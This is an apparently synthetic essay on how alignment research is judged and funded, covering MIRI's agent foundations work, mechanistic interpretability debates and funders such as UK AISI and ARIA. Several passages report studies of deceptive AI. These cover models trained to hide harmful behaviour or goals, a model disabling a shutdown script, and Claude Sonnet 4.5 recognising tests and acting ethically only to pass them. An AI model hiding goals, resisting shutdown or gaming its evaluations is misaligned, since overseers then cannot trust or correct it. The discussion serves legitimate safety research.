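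How much one enthusiastic review should count depends on what the other reviewers thought. Suppose a funder gives the research a 10% chance of being extremely valuable, and an outstanding researcher has a 30% chance of being enthusiastic about it if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. One enthusiastic review then raises the funder's estimate from 10% to 25%. If nine other equally good reviewers were unenthusiastic, the estimate falls to about 3%. Open Philanthropy was somewhere between these cases, because it had received many lukewarm reviews but most of those reviewers hadn't seen logical induction.

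The review also concerned the quality of a theory more than its use. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had written that renewing its support after two years would probably require impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, a stronger case that the research was relevant, or some other positive effect. It renewed the grant before the two years were up, and expert praise for a theorem doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another grant of $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019. Open Philanthropy saw the basic arguments for and against that grant much as it had before.

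### Dewey's estimate

Dewey accepted much of MIRI's reasoning in his own assessment, published in 2017. He agreed that nobody had a satisfactory account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, and that people who don't understand what they are building will probably make mistakes, some of which could be catastrophic. He also agreed that basic science done by people who were simply dissatisfied with the existing explanations had an excellent record of finding important truths.

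Dewey doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to the first advanced AI systems. MIRI sought a complete set of principles for good reasoning, and he couldn't find a case in which anyone had used such a set to design a real AI system or fix its faults. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them, but he considered this much weaker than the usefulness MIRI had in mind. He thought that if the approach were going to work for advanced systems, some early results should already apply to present ones.

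Dewey also thought that good basic science of AI should have won over more AI researchers. He considered MIRI's decision theory as a counterexample, since he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed this on social dynamics and poor communication, but he didn't think these explained why AI researchers were unconvinced, partly because the reviewers had described MIRI's papers accurately and thoughtfully.

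He estimated about a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI, if there were relatively little other alignment research. He cut this to about 10% because other approaches, such as training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of, might make the theory unnecessary. Both figures are conditional on the research reaching maturity. If the chance of its maturing in time were 30%, for example, the overall chance of a significant benefit would be 3%.

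Even so, Dewey wanted somebody to fund the work. Few other funders would, and he thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's view only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. He thought the field should be large enough to keep producing evidence about its usefulness, and that MIRI was already about the right size for that.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that basic theory helps with many faults at once, so critics shouldn't expect each theoretical problem to correspond to one fault. He compared the mistakes he feared to a small decision from the early 1970s, when the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs have had security holes because of it ever since. The example shows that early design choices can do lasting damage, but it is less clear that more theory would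 have prevented this one, since programmers already knew they could store the length.

### MIRI's own verdict

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* announced that a major and mostly secret set of research projects, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". Soares explained that the projects aimed to find practical new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of training neural networks. They were separate from MIRI's work on agent foundations, which continued.

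The failed project was close to what Rice and Manheim call precise specification, so the announcement counts against that promise. Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was flawed. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly compared with AI. A year earlier MIRI had reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results, and the results turned out to be the better guide to how the project would end. Outsiders could hardly have checked the progress or the results, because so much of the work was secret. But MIRI admitted the failure publicly, as Lakatos asked of anyone who stays with a degenerating programme, and moved its main efforts elsewhere.

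In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, the institute's new chief executive, wrote that MIRI would now give priority to policy and public communication, in the hope that governments would agree to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than people. He said that alignment researchers, "including at MIRI", had made little progress relative to what was needed. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's real advantage and that its experience in agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* confirmed the new priority, and the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June to work independently. MIRI (2024) praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time.

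This is a judgement about speed, and it can be right even if the mathematics is excellent. If a theory has a 20% chance of ever becoming useful, and half of the remaining successes arrive each decade, it has a 10% chance of being useful within ten years and less than a 4% chance within three.

A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would drop the research that a pause would make time for. If governments did agree to a long pause, the theory would have decades to mature. MIRI had considered keeping the research team as a separately funded group but decided against it. A donor who expects a pause, or who thinks AI will develop more slowly than MIRI expects, has less reason to stop supporting such research.

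Some of MIRI's ideas have found practical use, but mostly as concepts. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, and four colleagues, including Garrabrant, described how a trained system might acquire a goal of its own and behave well during training only so that its developers would deploy it. In 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and his colleagues trained language models to hide harmful behaviour, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. This looks like a success for deconfusion, since experimenters used a concept that theorists had made clearer. But the 2019 paper was an informal analysis of machine learning, so its influence is weak evidence of whether anyone will use MIRI's theorems.

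### Manheim's case for carrying on

In 2023 David Manheim, who had catalogued the four arguments with Rice, defended mathematical safety research against Yudkowsky's view that there was no longer time for it. He pointed out that many safety experiments investigate problems theorists had identified years earlier, and that theorists' arguments had influenced policy discussions at AI companies. He also thought the timing was uncertain. Fast AI progress would make every approach less likely to succeed, but theory would have more time to become useful if progress was slow or governments held it back.

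Manheim's most distinctive argument rests on a distinction between AI systems about as capable as people and much more capable ones. He thinks a combination of present methods, regulation and human supervision might let developers control the first kind for a decade or perhaps two, but would not be enough for systems far beyond human ability. He argues that mathematicians who start now could use that time to develop what people will need to control those later systems.

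This is a coherent reply to the complaint about short timelines, but it postpones the promised use. A theory once offered as necessary for the first advanced systems would now be for later ones, and it would help only if others had made the first ones safe enough. Under the rules the director's funder adopted, this revised promise should count as a new proposal. It might still be a good one, because mathematicians cost far less than large experiments and, as Manheim argued, would often be worse at experimental work. He also thought the research was unlikely to make AI more powerful. A commenter who broadly agreed with him was less sure, and had kept several ideas private for over a year for fear that they would make AI more powerful.

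### A thermometer for concepts

Wentworth agrees with Beth that people are too confused to solve alignment by trial and error. In *The Plan* (2021), he writes that no reasonable amount of work on the range of gliders will get anyone to the Moon. But he thinks theorists should try to build something along the way, because engineering shows them where they are confused. Failed attempts to build amplifiers, for example, led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors.

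Wentworth's engineering goal is a "thermometer of abstraction". An abstraction here is a summary that keeps what matters about a system and drops the rest, as temperature does for the motion of billions of molecules. His mathematics concerns which information survives at a distance. In a long game of telephone, where each player whispers a message to the next, only the information that every player copies perfectly remains at the end. He hopes that a device based on such results could identify the concepts in a trained neural network, such as the concept of a tree, and output them in a standard form.

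Such a device would let theorists find out when they are wrong. If it detects no concept of a tree in a network that reliably recognises trees, either the theory or the device needs more work. Wentworth counts getting a theory to work in practice as part of understanding, so he would consider a theorist who can't do it still confused. Beth never says how anyone could tell that she had become less confused. A working device would be useful even if it didn't lead to a full theory of agency.

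Wentworth thinks that MIRI made slow progress because it asked the wrong questions. For example, MIRI asked how an AI system could be sure that a successor it builds will keep its goals, and described both as systems that prove theorems about each other. Wentworth sees a more general problem about things that copy themselves, which would make it a starting point for a theory of evolution that biologists could test. He expects a theory that covers bacteria, markets and neural networks to be easier to find than a theory of one ideal machine, because there is much more data. He also expects it to be more likely to apply to whatever AI systems people build.

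Wentworth also made predictions that others can check. He hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, and expected that in about five years, around the end of 2026, the field would know which questions to ask and have the tools to answer them. Researchers in agent foundations still disagree about what success would look like, which suggests that the field as a whole will miss the date. Wentworth partly allowed for this by saying that he expected to have a workable approach himself, whether or not others adopted it. A funder should probably treat a miss as evidence against his estimate of how fast the work would progress, and ask separately whether the device has begun to work on real networks.

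### Should usefulness guide the daily work?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers discussed how closely agent foundations should follow its intended use. One of them argues that people enter the field because of alignment, but that it shouldn't determine their daily work. Many climate scientists chose their subject to limit the harm from climate change, but their work is to understand the climate, and a journal wouldn't reject a good paper on ocean currents for not showing how to reduce emissions. Similarly, on this view, researchers in agent foundations should ask how stable goals are, or whether a system can optimise strongly within limits, and leave the question of which goals an AI system should have to others. They should still choose problems whose solutions they expect to help with alignment, and keep checking that expectation as they work.

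Wentworth's criticism of MIRI gives this view some support. In his account, thinking about how to design a safe AI system led MIRI's researchers to a narrow theory about machines that prove theorems, and they might have found something more useful if they had just tried to understand agents. Open Philanthropy leaned the other way in 2016, writing that safety research was likely to be most effective in close contact with the latest work in machine learning. Researchers who work that closely with present systems would learn much sooner that a theory doesn't apply to those systems, but they might also give up on a theory that only applies to later ones.

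The comparison with climate science overlooks an important difference in how the two fields can test their ideas. Climate scientists who ignore practical uses for a year still have to explain measured temperatures, which can prove them wrong. A theorist of agency who ignores both practical uses and existing agents is guided only by proofs and a sense of what is interesting. Proofs can show that a theorem is correct, but not that it describes anything people will build. Separating the daily work from its use is therefore easier to defend for researchers who test their ideas on bacteria, markets or neural networks.

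Climate science has people such as engineers and government advisers whose job is to turn its findings into decisions. Agent foundations has few people in that role, so if its researchers don't look for uses themselves, perhaps nobody will. A funder could, for instance, pay an engineer at an AI company to spend a few months each year trying to apply the newest results, and to publish the failures as well as the successes.

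## Should interpretability research be judged by present tasks or by later understanding?

Interpretability researchers study neural networks that already exist, so they can find out whether their methods work much sooner than theorists of agency, who can work for years without using a real AI system. They disagree about how much these early results should count. Some think funders should judge interpretability by what it can do with today's models, while others think they should judge it by how close researchers are to understanding neural networks in general.

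Mechanistic interpretability, as this work is usually called, began with the second aim. Its most ambitious researchers hoped to work out what every part of a network computes and then check the network for dangerous goals. Observing a system's behaviour can't replace this check if, as Hubinger and his colleagues feared, the system might behave well only until its developers deploy it.

In December 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team would instead choose problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, turns out well. It would measure its progress on tasks it could carry out now.

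The team was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made towards the original goal. If researchers disable one part of a network, for example, other parts often compensate, which hides what the first part did. Most techniques also work poorly on models that reason at length and use tools. Meanwhile, models had become more interesting to study because they now showed hints of scheming and other behaviour that earlier models didn't. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and it took seriously the possibility that AGI would arrive in two to five years.

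*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues only that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good by working on present tasks. It says that ambitious interpretability could still succeed with more time and investment, and that such work is not useless and need not stop. But it adds that ambitious projects should also have to show results on tasks.

A funder who had paid for complete reverse-engineering should still count this as a changed goal. But the team made the change easy to recognise by announcing it and by answering "Maybe?" to the question of whether it was giving up.

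### What a year of sparse autoencoders taught

The team drew many of its lessons from one technique. At each step, a neural network's internal state is a long list of numbers, one for each neuron. Examining the neurons one at a time doesn't help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Imagine a network that uses only two neurons for three concepts. When it sees a cat, the neurons read (1, 0). A car gives (0, 1) and a tree gives (1, 1), so the first neuron responds to both cats and trees. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of patterns, here the three pairs of numbers, and describes each state as a sum of a few of them. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

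‖x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x is the state, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each f is that pattern's strength, which is never negative. The first part measures how badly the sum reconstructs the state. The second part penalises using many patterns, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers hope each pattern will stand for one concept a person can recognise.

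Researchers usually scored a sparse autoencoder by replacing the original network's internal state with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the network's predictions became, for a given number of active patterns. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that scored better, but it had trouble saying what the improvement meant. Nobody expected a perfect reconstruction or knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

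An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's state perfectly and still misidentify what it represents. In the imaginary network, the state (1, 1) could mean a tree, or a cat and a car together. Both descriptions reconstruct the state exactly, but the penalty is lower for the tree because it uses one pattern instead of two. The autoencoder therefore describes the state as a tree even if the picture shows a cat sitting on a car.

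The team learned more when it tried to use autoencoders for practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from their patterns, which people can inspect, would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier, but this generally wasn't the case. In one study, autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, although they did worse on English text. They also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

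Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Researchers used them to discover that models represent internally whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and to help extract a goal that others had hidden in a model. The team concluded that the technique was useful for discovery but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it, and made autoencoders a lower priority.

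This is fairly good evidence about autoencoders, partly because it counted against the team's own work. It is weaker evidence about reverse-engineering in general, since a different tool might succeed. An Oxford group's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) also notes that not all of an autoencoder's patterns are understandable or useful. It suggests researchers may need a different way to divide up a network's internal state, or might do better to question and edit models in ordinary language.

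### What makes a good proxy task?

A proxy task is a measurable present task on which success is meant to show progress towards a distant goal, which the DeepMind team calls a North Star. For example, researchers who want to stop future models from behaving differently when tested can look for a model that already does so and try to correct that behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would really make the researchers believe they had made progress towards the North Star.

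Passing a present test is stronger evidence that a method will work later if methods that won't work later usually fail the test. Suppose a funder thinks a new lie detector has a 20% chance of working on future systems. A detector that will work on them has a 90% chance of passing today's test, and one that won't has a 30% chance. A pass then raises the funder's estimate to 43%, and a failure lowers it to about 3%. If a detector that won't work on future systems had an 80% chance of passing, a pass would raise the estimate only to 22%, and the test would hardly be worth running to predict whether the detector will work on those systems.

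A proxy task can be about understanding as well as control. In an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. This resembles the check that reverse-engineering was supposed to make possible. The DeepMind team admires the experiment but points out that the searchers had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search. Researchers can't count on finding such documents when a model has acquired a goal by accident.

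A proxy task can also be a prediction that might turn out false. The team studied a model solving maths problems on a computer where it could disable a shutdown script. It sometimes did so, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They predicted that it would comply if the prompt said shutdown took priority over everything else, and it always did. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not cover every model.

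This result didn't require any knowledge of the model's internal workings. The team now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning, and trying elaborate ones only if those fail. This is a large concession because the field's original purpose was to look inside networks.

The main danger of a proxy task is that people optimise for it until it stops tracking the goal, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could score very well on a collection of clumsy lies but miss every strategic one.

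Honest researchers can cause the same problem by trying again. Suppose they test five variants of the lie detector and report success if any of them passes. If the variants wouldn't work on future systems and each independently has a 30% chance of passing, there is an 83% chance that at least one will pass. A reported success then raises the funder's estimate from 20% to only 23%, instead of 43%. To get the original value from the test, the funder would need to know about the failed attempts, or try the successful variant on new data.

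The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace it when it does. It also accepts that some problems have no good proxy yet. For example, future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and the team thinks detecting deception in such models is extremely important. But nobody knows what these models will look like, so the team would usually wait. This is sensible if researchers will have enough time to study the first such models once they appear. Otherwise, they will be least prepared for the problems that appear last.

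### A model that recognised its tests

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a team at DeepMind, takes its main example of useful partial understanding from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model. By the DeepMind team's account, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

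A group led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then reduced this recognition by altering the model's internal state. The usual method is to record a network's internal state on two contrasting prompts, here one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and take the difference, which researchers call a steering vector. Subtracting this vector while the model runs makes the model act less as if it were in a test. When Lindsey's group did this, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

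The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the intervention only partly suppressed the recognition. It could also be lower, because the steering vector might contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. One check would be to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. The team also regards today's alignment tests as highly contrived, which limits how far either figure applies to ordinary use.

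The experiment gives good reason to distrust the original 0%. The researchers got this result with a very incomplete understanding of the model, using a vector from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier.

But it takes less understanding to find a problem than to rule one out. A customs officer can prove that a passenger is smuggling by opening one suitcase, but has to open all of them to prove that the passenger isn't. Lindsey's group found some misbehaviour that the tests had missed, but it could not have shown that the model had no dangerous aims, which was the purpose of complete reverse-engineering.

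The example also gives less support to the DeepMind team's advice about how to work. The team prefers to choose a proxy task early, or to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for one. But its best example of a practical success came from Lindsey's group, which it reports usually starts from an interesting question, tries whatever seems promising, and finds objective tasks useful mainly for checking the result at the end.

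### The case for complete understanding

A few days after the announcement, Leo Gao defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger often discovers several false assumptions at once. Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to carry over to AGI, which he expects to look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

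Gao agrees that a field needs ways to measure its progress, and thinks ambitious interpretability has them. Researchers can propose a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to produce a behaviour, then replace everything outside it with average values. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is at least sufficient to produce it.

In 2022 researchers used a test of this kind on a language model that had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, making more than 1,500 in total, and the explanation left out another major type of component. By late 2025, Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, often after a day's work and using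 a slightly stricter test.

Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 researchers explained an existing model. He thinks the method could be extended to existing models, and hopes researchers could learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 by first making an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. Researchers are still far from interpreting the largest language models, which have many billions of parameters. In January 2026, a collection called AlgZoo included networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that were still uninterpreted.

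The strongest measures Gao can think of give every existing technique a score of exactly zero. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve. But researchers can't yet use those measures to tell a good technique from a bad one, so they have to rely on weaker ones. Gao's measures at least test whether an explanation is correct, which reconstruction error doesn't. A funder could reasonably pay for progress on them without demanding a use for each result, as long as the tests keep getting stricter.

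One commenter doubted that complete understanding was possible even in principle, because an AI system learns more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter argued that if ambitious researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable, it is hard to see how they differ from pragmatic researchers.

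Another commenter replied, in effect, that they differ in how long their methods will last. If developers use a detector to decide which models to keep, they will tend to select models whose bad intentions the detector misses. Someone who understood the network could correct the cause of those intentions instead, and might be harder to fool. This commenter thought an ambitious project is promising if it could produce results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That is a good standard, but a funder who uses it will learn very little in the first few years.

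Other researchers reject the choice between the two approaches. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025), a reply to both camps, argues that each gets something important right but also misses something. It agrees with the pragmatic camp that research should start from actual behaviour and data.

Interpretability research has already had some uses. Potts (2025) answers the complaint that it has produced no major innovations by listing improvements in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of explaining an image classifier's decisions to find a better classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads, small mechanisms that help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen, led to better designs for another type of model.

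These cases support the general claim that understanding networks is useful but, like other lists of successes, they don't show how often it is useful. The understanding was also used to improve AI systems' performance, whereas the original promise was to check those systems for dangerous aims.

### Discoveries that nobody planned

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected to the DeepMind team's reasons for choosing projects. He argued that people often make important discoveries out of open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to give the most important ones a theory of change in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had developed those theories, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

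The DeepMind team had partly conceded this, writing that undirected research might well produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it. But the team thought researchers already did too much of it, because they enjoy it. At the two-week limit, researchers were meant to decide whether to continue, and they could carry on if they saw signs of progress.

Newton and Darwin were also chosen as examples because they succeeded, so they are poor evidence of a curious researcher's chances today. Ngo's objection is stronger against theories of change than against proxy tasks. Newton couldn't have said what his mechanics would be used for, but he could show that it accounted for the orbits of the planets. The DeepMind team counts making a prediction that could turn out wrong as a proxy task, so Newton's theory would have passed.

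Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people think such work can substantially reduce the risks of AI. Ngo then clarified that he wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He worried that pragmatic interpretability research would be aimed at engineering but drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. For example, stopping models from acting differently in tests could help fix them or merely help show that they were dangerous.

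Wei Dai raised a different objection, that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about, and that curious researchers who ignore strategy can therefore do harm. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field gave up that aim when it began to pursue measurable performance. He admitted that it is easy to make history fit such a theory afterwards.

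### Reasons that are too easy to find

In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo extends his criticism to much of alignment research. He argues that researchers who justify their work by its expected consequences can nearly always find a justification for what they already want to do. The future could go in many ways, and almost any project helps in some of them. Someone who wants money, prestige or a feeling of importance can concentrate on the futures in which their project helps. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the researcher is choosing among reasons for one project rather than among projects.

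Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and includes himself in the criticism. Much of his evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and others presented this as a first step towards ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Ngo thinks most of the later steps never followed, while the first step helped make chatbots popular products.

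He gives examples from three companies:

- At OpenAI, Dario Amodei justified building larger language models partly by saying that alignment research needed them. Some researchers joined WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, on the ground that looking things up would make models more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".
- At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving helped to start the company's first large language model, then led work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. The team presented the chatbot as alignment research, and Ngo considers it important for Google's later Gemini models.
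- Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that the company was creating a more capable system in order to have something to align.

Ngo also attacks the common argument that holding back one ingredient of AI progress creates an "overhang": the ingredient may later catch up suddenly, so it is safer to advance it now. He found people making this argument about algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would keep progress slow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him that faster progress on algorithms would make a later surge in computing power less dangerous. Ngo stopped believing him when he heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

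Some of this evidence is weaker than Ngo suggests. He thinks people were insincere when they called language models a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, because all three companies then added reinforcement learning. But someone could sincerely believe that adding a little of it to a language model is safer than training an agent that way from the start. Christiano has also argued that human feedback wasn't very important to ChatGPT's success. Ngo replies that human raters preferred a model trained with it to one more than a hundred times larger trained without it. But he also notes another researcher's point that training on raters' preferences probably exaggerated the improvement, which is the same problem as optimising a proxy task too hard.

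Ngo doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. He claims that people who often achieve the opposite of what they intended shouldn't be trusted with great power, and he proposes several norms:

- Researchers should treat an argument that their work helps "on the margin" like an investor's claim to know when a bubble will burst.
- They should choose as if many other people were going to make the same choice.
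- They should state the beliefs on which a decision depends, and say publicly when those beliefs turn out to be false or when they change their minds.
- They should sometimes be willing to give up money, prestige or power.

In the comments he added that people should assume an appeal to hypothetical alternatives that nobody can evaluate is rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. He favours research that aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of integrity. The DeepMind team's announcement already follows part of his advice by stating the beliefs its approach depends on, such as wanting results within ten years.

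### Would deeper research be any harder to rationalise?

The most detailed reply came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check. He accepted that he would have made many of Christiano's choices, and that he should change his approach if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had counted the harms without weighing the benefits. For instance, without those choices, models could have been much more destructive or their reasoning unreadable. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably make such comparisons, so he looks at how people reason instead.

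Marks also defended judging research by its applications, because they help to separate real insights from illusory ones. He thought Ngo was overconfident about recognising real progress by argument alone, and noted that Ngo often praises interpretability although many researchers in the field think it is full of illusory progress. Ngo replied that he mainly admires the field's early work on circuits, before sparse autoencoders. He thinks that asking only whether a method works reveals very little, and that people can take decades to recognise a breakthrough.

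Both could be right, but Marks's standard is much more useful to a funder. A researcher who rationalises can claim that a project is leading to deep understanding as easily as that it will make AI safer, and outsiders may have to wait decades to find out whether either claim is true. A test on a present model can at least show within a month that a project's supporters are wrong. Ngo's argument is still a good reason to question the claimed connection between the test and the distant goal, because that is where researchers can most easily believe what suits them. WebGPT, for example, might have passed a fair test of honesty and still have mattered mostly as a step towards ChatGPT.

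A commenter, Lukas, questioned whether Ngo could show that rationalisation was widespread without estimating the size of the harms. Lukas thought that reasoning about alternatives was difficult but unavoidable, and that strict rules against it would exclude too many good projects. Another exchange produced evidence against Ngo's account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies, had praised an early paper on using human feedback to train models to summarise text. He liked it because its researchers expected the method to break down if they optimised too hard, and measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

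Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague studies complex AI systems, doubted that many people could follow Ngo's norms. In early 2023 his group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to think, and chose not to publish them. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo hopes that small communities will learn to reward such restraint. That would be difficult for a funder, who couldn't tell from a list of publications whether a group had held back a dangerous idea or never had one.

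## How do alignment funders decide on research that may pay off late?

A funder can't know whether an alignment project will matter in ten years, so it asks applicants for things it can check now, such as a plan, a budget and a list of earlier work. Funders differ most in how much they want to know about how the research will eventually be used.

### What applicants have to show

UK AISI launched its fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies. It offered most projects between £50,000 and £1 million. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, assessors first asked whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. An actionable proposal needed tangible outputs and "pathways for impact". Teams needed a track record and listed their five most relevant earlier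 outputs on the first form.

The demand for a pathway was easier to meet than it sounds, because applicants could explain either how people would apply their findings or just how they planned to share them. A theorist could meet it by planning to publish a paper and present it to AI companies, without promising that anyone would use the theorem.

More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, and new partners raised the total funding to £27 million. Before the final decision, staff worked with each shortlisted team on its theory of change, plan and budget, over a planned four weeks. This probably kept some good ideas from being rejected because their applications were badly written. It also made the finished theory of change weaker evidence about the applicants, since the funder had helped to write it. UK AISI partly allowed for this by keeping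 those staff off the final assessment panel.

The successful projects make quite different promises. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a way to train neural networks whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They will test it at a meaningful scale and check whether the predictability helps them steer training towards safer results, so they could find out fairly soon if it doesn't. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris want to apply the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, which can be built to remember or forget. They hope to give policymakers and developers principled tools, but it is harder to say what would show that they had failed.

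OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company said that no single organisation could make AGI safe, and that it wanted to support ideas researchers can pursue outside the leading AI companies. UK AISI's guidance allowed each coalition member to score applications by its own criteria, so a project might have to satisfy both an AI company and a government.

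Coefficient Giving makes more of the applicant's case for them. In early 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and planned to spend about $40 million in five months. Applicants began by submitting 300 words. Coefficient Giving explained which dangers it had in mind and what it wanted to see in each area. One example project was a harder and more realistic set of harmful tasks for testing whether models refuse them, because the funder had heard that models are easier to trick when a task contains obvious fakes like "John Doe". Somebody who proposes that project hardly needs a theory of change, since the funder has supplied one, but somebody whose idea fits none of the 21 areas has to persuade the funder from scratch. The areas included theoretical work, but a list like this will tend to favour research whose usefulness the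 funder can already see.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that backs high-risk research, gives more weight to one person's judgement. Applicants send a concept paper of at most three pages, and a programme director chooses the projects. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme initially aimed to get powerful AI to work under mathematical guarantees of safety. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 plan, repeats ARIA's condition for all its programmes, that the work should be unlikely to happen without the agency. The director of the bacterium laboratory needed the same premise for her vaccine. ARIA soon tested that premise more directly than most funders do.

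### When a funder changes its mind

In 2024 ARIA planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would train AI systems to use the mathematical tools from its Safeguarded AI programme. It cancelled the grant in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He believed many of the abilities he had meant to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He also thought he would probably have rejected every team, and a colleague had asked why they didn't just stop.

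The work ARIA cancelled could have succeeded completely and still added almost nothing, because AI companies would have done it first. An estimate of its chance of success would not have reflected this. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools themselves, which it expected to become more valuable as AI systems got better at using them.

ARIA also cancelled a second planned round of funding, which would have applied the programme's methods to physical systems such as energy networks, partly to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. Funders rarely name the assumption that failed, and doing so lets other people check whether the revised programme still depends on it.

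The revised programme aims to help society withstand AI-related dangers, starting with insecure software. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, writes that ARIA changed the goal because international agreement on the original safeguards had become less likely. Applicants now have to build production-grade software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. They work in eight-week cycles, a separate team attacks what they have built, and ARIA looks for credible interest in real-world deployment.

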